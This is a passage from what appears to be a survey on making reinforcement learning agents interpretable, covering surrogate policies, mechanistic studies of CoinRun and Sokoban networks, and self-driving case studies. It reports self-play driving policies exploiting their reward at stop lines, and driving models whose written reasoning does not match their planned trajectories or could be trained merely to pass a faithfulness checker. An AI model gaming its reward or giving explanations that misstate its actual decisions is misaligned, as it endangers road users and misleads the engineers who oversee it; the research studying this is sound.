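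SILVER calculates these values for the states an agent visits and groups states with similar values, one group per action. It then finds states about halfway between two groups, where the policy is presumably close to switching actions, and fits a linear formula to them. The original version handles only two actions and needs named inputs, as in CartPole and MountainCar.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER to two Atari games. As with the Ms. Pac-Man tree discussed earlier, the inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the frames. There is one boundary state for each pair of actions, so Ms. Pac-Man, with nine actions, has 36 and Road Runner, with 18, has 153. Qian and Zhao label each of these states with the network's action and fit a tree or formula to the labeled states, so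 the surrogate for the entire Ms. Pac-Man policy learns from only 36 examples.

In tests of each surrogate's fidelity over 100 episodes, a logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network in 82.9% of states, mispredicting the network's action about once every six steps, and played badly. A decision tree for Road Runner agreed in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than its network. The tree may play well, but it explains the network poorly, because in almost half of states it gives a reason for an action the network didn't choose.

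In ReShap, the successor to this method, Qian and colleagues dropped the boundary states and fitted the surrogates to all states visited in 1,000 episodes. Trees for Road Runner earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the return of the two networks they imitated. A third network always took the same action in both Atari games, so any surrogate could match it perfectly without explaining anything.

Both methods take their test states from ordinary play, so a high fidelity score says little about situations the agent seldom meets.

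### Probes, interventions and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's weights and its activations, the values its units take for a given input. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict something from the activations, such as where a box will go next. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

To test whether certain activations help to cause a behaviour, researchers change them while the network is running. They can ablate the activations, which means setting them to zero or to their average value, or push them towards values that represent something else. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the activations help to cause it.

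A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers look for circuits as well as features because a list of features describes activations in isolation, whereas many behaviours come from components working together across several layers.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of this kind. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The network takes a 64 by 64 colour image and outputs action probabilities and an estimate of its chance of success. The researchers calculated how much each unit in a hidden layer contributed to this estimate and grouped the units into a few features. Several features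 corresponded to objects, including coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

The features helped explain individual errors. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

To test the labels, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received a chosen feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction among the activations $a$, the edit replaces $a$ with

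$$a - \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 1.04% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.10% |

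The edits had the intended effects and did little other damage. (Enemies can turn around, which may explain the extra failures in the third row.) But if the network detected buzzsaws only through the labelled feature, removing it should have increased failures as much as making the buzzsaws invisible. It caused only about 39% of that increase, and repeated editing reached no more than about 50% without harming other abilities. The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in ways the researchers had not identified.

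Their account also covers only one part of the network. The readable features were in the third of five convolutional layers. Earlier layers seemed to respond mostly to memorised colour patterns, and later ones to mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

Hilton and colleagues noticed that the readable layer dealt with objects, which are also what the game randomises. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops readable features for a kind of thing, such as objects, if and only if that kind of thing varies enough during training. To test it, they trained networks on fixed sets of levels. Two researchers then judged the features of two networks for each set size, and the table shows the averages.

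| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on few levels can memorise them and does not need a general coin detector. The trend is clear, but the judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher considered 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network was trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

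### Plans inside a Sokoban network

More recent studies have explained much more of an agent, though in a simpler setting. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A recurrent network called DRC plays the game well without an explicit transition model, and it solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move. This looks like planning, but it might also come from complicated habits.

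Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it and the direction from which the player would next enter it. Given only a square's 32 activations, the probes did much better than probes given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had more time.

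To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution, then tried to make the network choose the long one by adding the probes' directions to its activations. They used 200 levels to test the player's path and 200 to test a box's path, each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Depending on the layer, the player took the longer path in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed the box along the longer path in 56% to 81%. Random directions of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of attempts for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. The plans therefore influence what the agent does, although the interventions on boxes often failed.

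*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) used the weights to explain how the network makes its plans.

The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one value per square of the board. In some channels, a high value at a square means a box there will move right, and other channels represent the other directions in the same way. This makes the plan readable without a probe. The researchers labeled 75 channels and found no clear pattern in the other 21.

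The network builds a plan in several steps:

1. Its first layers mark squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small filters extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it so that another can form.
4. If two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

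The filters in the second step encode how a move changes a position. They are part of a transition model, although nobody gave the agent one or trained it to predict the next state.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels by changing the channels and observing the agent.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths | Levels solved fell by 57.6% |
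| Erase the memory of the other 37 channels | Levels solved fell by 10.5% |
| Erase the memory of 37 random path channels | Levels solved fell by 41.3% |
| Force a different move through the channels for the next action | Worked in about 99% of cases |
| Force a different move through the box channels | Worked in 86.3% of cases |
| Force a different move through the player channels | Worked in 53.2% of cases |

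The last figure is low partly because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where the player was pushing one. The same kinds of channel and filter appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

The account also led to successful predictions. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 board after the researchers made its path-extending filters 1.4 times as strong. They also found that a short path usually wins because it is the first to connect a box to a target, not because the network stores a penalty for each step. The reward function, which subtracts 0.1 points per step, could not have revealed this on its own. Knowing the mechanism, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two paths.

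Even so, much remains unexplained. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict the channels' values from the board and the agent's later moves, the average correlation was 0.66 for box channels, 0.48 for channels that combine several directions, and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. They regard these figures as lower limits because they used a simple linear model. Their simplified account also omits the cell state, one of the network's two forms of memory, because they considered it irrelevant to most levels. Replacing it with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%.

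The inputs were also very easy to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues' network received one coloured pixel per square, or 300 numbers for the whole board, and Bush and colleagues' network received a symbolic description. Neither network had to find a box in a realistic image. The studies therefore show that people can largely decode a learned planner, but they don't show that this is possible for one that starts from camera images.

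### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers can also train a network so that it is easier to analyze later. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models that predict Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each unit therefore had few connections for a person to trace.

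For 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the string. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

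A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Very long lists did cause this mistake, including in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure makes the explanation much more convincing than if it only fit past behaviour.

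Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They worked out only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A small game-playing network might be a better candidate, since a DQN has fewer than two million weights, but these experiments didn't include any agents.

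### Could this route reach full interpretability?

The Sokoban network is the best evidence that interpreting a trained network could produce a fully interpretable agent. It began as a single opaque, model-free network, and researchers found a plan, part of a transition model, and values that work somewhat like Q-values inside it. These are close to the components that a fully interpretable agent needs, and obtaining them did not reduce the agent's performance. If every channel and weight had a confirmed meaning, the network would be decomposable in Lipton's sense, although still far too large to simulate by hand.

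Two other findings suggest that the method might extend to larger tasks. Readable policies become harder to find as tasks grow, but if the diversity hypothesis is right, networks become easier to read as their training becomes more varied. Software can also do some of the work of finding circuits. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits for twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The agent then recovered known circuits for behaviours it hadn't trained on, though a separate search for each behaviour still found smaller circuits more efficiently.

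One obstacle is that networks can store several features in the same units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network has only two units to represent three objects:

| On the screen | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Buzzsaw | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit stands for a single object. The code works well if the objects rarely appear together, but a screen with all three looks the same as an empty one. Real networks show similar overlaps. The coin feature in CoinRun also responds strongly to a white square in the corner of the image, which indicates that the player is running right at full speed. Even the sparse models spread some concepts over several units that also have other functions.

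The parts of a network's computation that an account leaves out may also matter most in unusual situations. When something odd happened in CoinRun, much of the network's estimate often came from outside the features that Hilton and colleagues had identified. Their agent failed in only about one level in 200, so an account could correctly explain 99% of levels and still miss all the failures, which engineers most need to understand.

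Finally, researchers can confirm an explanation only on the inputs they try. Describing the weights helps, because they are the same for every input, and Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their work with explanations that hold for a single prompt. But the labels still come from watching the network in particular situations. Some units in the sparse circuits had a clear meaning in the test task and additional meanings elsewhere in the training data. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so a small mistake can take it into situations where nobody has checked the labels.

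## Autonomous driving as a test case

Glanois and colleagues used autonomous driving as their example of a task that needs a highly interpretable agent. A self-driving car usually has several cameras, and many cars add radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A single colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million numbers, about 62 times as many as a frame of Pong. Other road users react to the car and to each other. If ten of them could each stop, continue or turn, a transition model would have to cover 59,049 combinations of actions.

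Steering and acceleration are also continuous, so the policy has to compute an amount instead of picking one of six joystick moves. The reward has to balance safety against progress and comfort. The most dangerous situations are rare, so an agent gets little practice in them and ordinary tests seldom include them.

### Yielding to a half-hidden pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and its cameras pick up a head and one shoulder behind a parked van 25 metres ahead. With comfortable braking of 2.5 m/s², the car needs $v^2/2a = 20$ metres to stop. It therefore has half a second to decide whether to brake before it would have to brake harder to stop in time.

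| Step | What the car works out | What a person would have to be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Someone is standing behind the van, mostly out of view | The label and position, the area the sensors can't see, and how the image led to the label |
| Prediction | There is a 5% chance that the pedestrian steps out and the car hits them if it doesn't brake | What the 5% depends on, such as the pedestrian's movement or a nearby crossing |
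| Reward | A collision costs 200 points, and braking costs 6 in lost time and discomfort | The terms and their weights |
| Action | Brake, because 5% of 200 is 10, which is more than 6 | The rule that compares the two costs |

With these numbers, the car should brake whenever the predicted risk is above 3%. Anyone can check the reward and the rule, but whether the car brakes depends on whether the prediction is 2% or 5%, and an opaque network's estimate comes with no explanation.

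An ordinary list of objects isn't enough as input either. If the van hid the pedestrian completely, the list would contain only the van, as it would if nobody were there. A careful driver slows down anyway because the space behind the van is out of sight, so a readable driving agent needs a variable for what it can't see.

### The log of Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software stored the label and predicted path of each object it detected. In its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) used these records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

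| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

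Investigators used the log to find a fault that camera footage alone could not have shown. Each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. If it had started braking 5.2 seconds before impact, it could have stopped in time with gentle, steady braking of about 1.9 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, it would have needed about 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. The software then waited another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms.

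The log doesn't show why the labels kept changing, because that happened inside the perception system. Readable labels also didn't prevent the crash. The safety board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. But people had written the rule that discarded the earlier positions, so engineers could have found it by reading the code. A single network that had learned to drive from pixels might not have contained such a rule or produced labels to log.

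### Readable controllers

Researchers have made the last step, from inputs to action, readable in simple driving tasks. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train small decision trees in which each leaf contains a short linear formula for steering or acceleration. Like Hirota and colleagues' trees, these stay hard throughout training, so they don't have to be converted from soft trees afterwards. Conversion can make a policy much worse. In a lane-keeping task, it reduced an ordinary soft tree's score from 465 to −43,526.

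The table compares trees that use two inputs per leaf with the best of three neural networks of different sizes.

| Task | Inputs | Tree's score (parameters) | Best network's score (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a curving lane | 12 | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Smoothing traffic on a one-lane ring | 44 | 121.9 (125) | 121.8 (151) |
| Smoothing traffic on a multi-lane ring | 66 | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
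| Smoothing traffic on a figure of eight | 28 | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

The trees did about as well as the networks. Paleja and colleagues report an advantage of up to 33% for the trees, which matches the multi-lane result if one compares the tree with the average of the three networks. The tree's advantage over the best network is only 3%.

All the trees have 16 leaves, so each decision takes four tests and a short formula. But the simulator supplied the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles, and the tasks involved no pedestrians. Like the racing programs for TORCS, these trees show that a readable controller can steer a car when another system supplies a description of the road.

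*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network controller with 19 artificial neurons and 253 connections, loosely modelled on the nervous system of a worm. The controller learned to imitate human driving from hours of recordings made around Boston, and it kept a real car in its lane. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) quotes the researchers as saying that they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision.

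That claim covers only the controller. A convolutional network first turns the camera image into 32 unnamed features. The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, and the controller's 253 connections can account for only a small share of them. The researchers found that the system focused on the edge of the road and the horizon, which is reassuring, but tracing a signal back through the controller's 19 neurons still leads to an unnamed feature. The system also controls only the steering, so it does not handle decisions such as whether to yield.

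### A picture decoded from the hidden state

*Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Li and Tomizuka, describes a more ambitious agent that learns to drive from camera and lidar images, using reinforcement learning in the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated town has about six kilometres of road and 100 other vehicles. One network compresses the history of sensor images into a latent state of 288 numbers, and another predicts the next latent state. The policy maps the latent state to steering and acceleration.

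For human readers, a decoder turns the same latent state into a view from above, called a mask. The mask shows the road, the planned route, the agent's car in red and other road users in green. The decoder learns from correct masks supplied by the simulator.

The reward is fully readable:

$$r = 200\,r_{\text{collision}} + v + 10\,r_{\text{fast}} + r_{\text{out}} - 5\alpha^2 + 0.2\,r_{\text{lat}} - 0.1.$$

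Here $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is the steering angle. The terms $r_{\text{collision}}$, $r_{\text{fast}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are −1 if the car collides, exceeds 8 m/s or leaves its lane, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The term $r_{\text{lat}}$ penalises sharp cornering.

A reader can find weaknesses in this formula without running the agent. It has no term for red lights. The speeding penalty is a flat 10 points, so driving straight at 19 m/s earns more per step than driving at the limit. The agent may never have had a chance to exploit this in the crowded town, but the same reward could encourage speeding on an open road.

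The agent drove much better than four standard methods, most of which hardly learned to drive. Over 10,000 frames, the decoded masks differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the ball in Pong, a small object has little effect on this average. A vehicle covering 32 of the mask's 4,096 pixels could be missing from a decoded mask and add less than 0.008 to the error.

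Chen and colleagues also used the masks to examine two collisions. In one, the vehicle that the agent hit was missing from the mask. In the other, the vehicle was partly in the agent's lane, but the mask showed it entirely in its own lane. Both masks suggest that perception failed, so engineers could start their investigation there.

### Why the picture may not explain the action

The policy never receives the mask. The decoder and the policy both read the latent state, and each can use different parts of it.

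Suppose the latent state contains just two numbers, the car's recent speed $v$ and the distance $d$ to an obstacle. The decoder uses $d$ to draw the obstacle in exactly the right place. The policy plans for the car to travel $5.8v + 0.02d$ metres in the next six seconds. At 10 m/s, that is 58.8 metres if the obstacle is 40 metres away and 58.2 metres if it is 10 metres away. The car would hit the obstacle in both cases, even though the decoded image is accurate.

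As with Dreamer 4's decoded pictures, the mask can leave out information that the policy uses, such as the colour of a traffic light. Chen and colleagues' latent state may well include that colour, because a decoder must also reconstruct the camera image from it during training. If the agent stopped at a red light, the mask would show only a stationary car on an empty road.

To test directly whether the mask reflects what the policy relies on, an engineer could change the latent state just enough to remove a vehicle from the mask, then check whether the policy still brakes. Mask accuracy can't replace this test because it measures only how well the mask matches the road. An engineer could also make the mask the policy's only input. Chen and colleagues trained a version that receives a correct mask instead of sensor images, but it still compresses the mask into a latent state before choosing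 an action.

### Concepts on a real car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) adds named concepts to a driving planner and tests the modified planner on a real car. The original planner receives a list of objects from a separate perception system. It generates 146 possible trajectories, and a network scores each by how closely it resembles human driving. The planner learned from 80 hours of human driving through inverse reinforcement learning, a form of imitation that infers a reward from what people do.

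The new version, CW-Net, replaces the last layer of the scoring network. A classifier turns each trajectory's internal code into eight or ten concept values, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new layer calculates the score from these values alone. In simulation, CW-Net's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1%.

The researchers then drove on closed sites with a safety driver, who could see the concept values on a screen. Three incidents changed the driver's understanding of the car:

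- The car kept stopping before a passenger pick-up area. The driver blamed the area, but "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again.
- The car braked beside a traffic cone while "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked. It braked at the same place after the researchers removed the cone, so the cone wasn't the cause.
- The car always stopped for a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

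The last case is the most valuable because the car's behaviour looked safe. The low reading made the driver more cautious, and later analysis proved the driver right. In an online study of 120 people, those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impressions than those who saw a generic explanation (3.4 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale).

The concept values alone determine the score, which is why Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful, but the names given to those values are much less reliable. On average, the classifier detected 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct. So few values, with so many errors, would be unlikely to reproduce the original planner's choices among 146 trajectories if they contained only the information their names describe. Training also adjusts the classifier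 to help choose the right trajectory, which is how concept leakage usually arises.

Another reason the parked-vehicle incident is weaker evidence is that its explanation was post hoc. In that test, the original planner drove the car and a separate classifier supplied the concepts.

### Learning to drive by self-play

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers trained driving policies by self-play, in which copies of a policy control the surrounding traffic. As the policy improves, the traffic becomes more demanding, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. The best-known example, Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025), produced robust driving policies but used only synthetic maps. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may drift from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

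Self-play policies often receive lists of numbers that describe the road and nearby vehicles, which are fairly readable inputs. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning directly from pixels still takes too much compute for large models. Its method first trains a teacher on such lists, then uses DAgger to train a student that receives images. VIPER did the reverse in Pong, where the teacher received images of the screen and the student was a decision tree with named inputs. A car with only cameras needs a student that works from pixels, so the driving method gives up the readable inputs in its final step.

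Readable inputs and rewards don't reveal every behavior that self-play produces. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, intended for real traffic there. The policies exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A careful reader of the reward formula might have spotted the loophole at the stop lines, but would not have found the reliance on other drivers there, because it developed from training with copies of the same policy driving the other cars.

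### Models that write out their reasoning

Another type of driving system, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images, writes a short plain-English text that appears to explain its driving, and outputs a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a prominent example, takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a sentence linking a cause to a decision, and a second network then produces a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. Training begins with imitation and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards good reasoning and agreement between the text and the trajectory. NVIDIA reports that this second stage improved agreement by 37%.

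Its successors include Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA released the latter for commercial use in August 2026, according to TMTPost's *NVIDIA Releases Alpamayo 2 Super Self-Driving Model* (2026, in Chinese), and presents its reasoning output as a way for developers to check the car's decisions. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a much smaller camera-only policy, with 68 million parameters, scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator.

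The text a driving model generates explains its decision only if the text helps to produce the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models generate both from the same visual features without making the trajectory depend on the text. In Alpamayo, the trajectory network receives the text, so researchers can edit the text and measure the effect on the trajectory.

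*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir et al., 2026) tests four models by reversing or replacing their stated decision, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measuring how much the trajectory changes. The researchers subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, then compared the results with the effect of blanking out the cameras to put them on a common scale. In Alpamayo 1.5, the strongest edit moved the trajectory 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to deleting the text or replacing it with filler than to changing its meaning.

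They also compared the direction in the unedited text with the side on which the trajectory ended:

| Model | Scenes in which text and trajectory matched |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, on two datasets | 187 of 202 and 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 |

In the Alpamayo models, the stated direction matched the side where the car ended up no more often than chance. This measure is crude, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right will still end up on the right. But in Alpamayo 1.5, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart, so the stated direction was almost useless for predicting where the car would go. Manalu and colleagues report that the tested version of R1 had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 had, and its text influenced the trajectory more, but its stated directions were no more accurate.

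The text did depend on the scene, since when the researchers erased an object from the camera images, it no longer appeared in the models' text. A reader could therefore find the text accurate about the road and still be misled about what the car would do next.

### A hazard in the network but not in the plan

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied a case similar to the yielding example, a stationary obstacle in the lane ahead. In simulated scenes, 58% of the trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 hit the obstacle. They then trained a linear probe to detect whether an obstacle was present from the network's visual representation. The probe scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Even so, every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away produced trajectories that hit it.

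To find out what the plan did depend on, they removed one input at a time. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the written reasoning for another text had the smallest effect. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of texts calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, while the planned distance grew by 0.41 metres. The plan clearly did not match the text, although this test doesn't isolate the effect of the text because turning the vehicle also changed the image.

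The failure persisted when the model could replan as the car approached the obstacle. In 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, it hit the vehicle in 13. The researchers then added a penalty that pushed each trajectory towards stopping before the obstacle. The penalty used the obstacle's exact position and left the network's weights unchanged, and it eliminated the collisions. The network could therefore represent the obstacle and produce a safe stop, but the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

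Human driving data may encourage this. A car's speed in the next few seconds is usually close to its speed in the last few, so a policy that copies its past speed scores well. KE:SAI lists this "copycat problem" among the main challenges in training driving policies. Cercola and colleagues add that recordings rarely show a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed, because human drivers avoid that situation. Their obstacles were all simulated, so their results don't give a crash rate for real roads.

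Other models show similar gaps. Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words, often mentioned a stopped vehicle when one was in the way, but it chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with or without one. When *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song et al., 2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, false text about the car's situation, the model described the scene correctly but planned a path that followed the false text.

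Researchers are now trying to remove the mismatch through training. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) reward a planner both for accurate trajectories and for reasoning that a separate model, Pinocchio, rates as faithful. Edits and ablations like those above would still be necessary, because the planner could learn to write text that Pinocchio rates as faithful without being faithful.

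### What vehicle rules require

Vehicle rules mostly require records of what an automated system did and documents about its design, rather than reasons for individual manoeuvres. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer must also explain the safety concept to the approval authority and list the variables the system senses. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

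The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. The Act largely exempts vehicles covered by the EU's separate approval rules, but the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules for those vehicles.

If the Uber car in Tempe had stored only the events listed in Regulation No. 157, investigators would not have had the changing object labels and predicted paths. Those records existed because Uber's engineers had built a system with named objects and chosen to log the labels and paths.

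## Is partial transparency enough?

The labels that Uber's test car stored helped investigators, even though nobody could read the perception network that produced them. An agent that people can read only in part may therefore be good enough for some purposes. Someone who wants full interpretability for high-stakes uses such as driving could argue as follows:

1. People must inspect a high-stakes agent before they use it.
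2. The inspection must reveal the real reasons for the agent's actions.
3. An opaque component can hide those reasons.
4. Every component must therefore be interpretable.

Glanois and colleagues make nearly the same argument. They want engineers to inspect agents before deployment, and they conclude that all of an agent's components "have arguably to be intelligible". They are right to hedge, because each premise is open to challenge.

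### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the best-known case for interpretable models in such decisions, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use a model they can understand from the start rather than an opaque model with a second model to explain it. The second model can't be completely faithful to the original, because it would then equal the original and make it unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the second model is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones. Even a model that agrees almost perfectly may use different features to reach the same outputs.

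Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race because race mattered in their model. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that a simple model of its scores can't show whether it does.

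Rudin also argues that accurate models need not be opaque. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

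Rudin suggests a possible legal mandate that would bar organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

This evidence comes from prediction models, mostly with named inputs such as age. Rudin says that vision models can also have some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, but these are weaker than a readable path from image to action. Rudin's proposed mandate also permits an opaque agent if no interpretable one can drive as well, so it is less strict than the four-step argument.

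### Testing an agent without reading it

Engineers could approve an agent because it behaves well in tests, without looking inside it. Testing works for any agent, including one that acts on images, and it measures the behaviour that people care about. Its main weakness is that it can miss serious failures, because they are rare.

Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of a fatal crash in each mile, independently of other miles. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

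$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To show that they meet a standard of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, close to the US average for human drivers, self-driving cars have to travel 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the network, because the new policy may behave differently.

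A simulator can provide the test miles much faster, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the test. An agent that relies on an accidental feature will pass as long as the feature is present, as the Pong agents did while they could see the opponent's paddle.

Engineers who suspect such a shortcut can test for it directly. Inspection is therefore useful even to someone who trusts only tests, because it can suggest which tests to run, as reading the decision tree did in Pong.

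### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves that a policy behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. For a network that takes images as input, the set is often one recorded image and all the images that differ from it only slightly.

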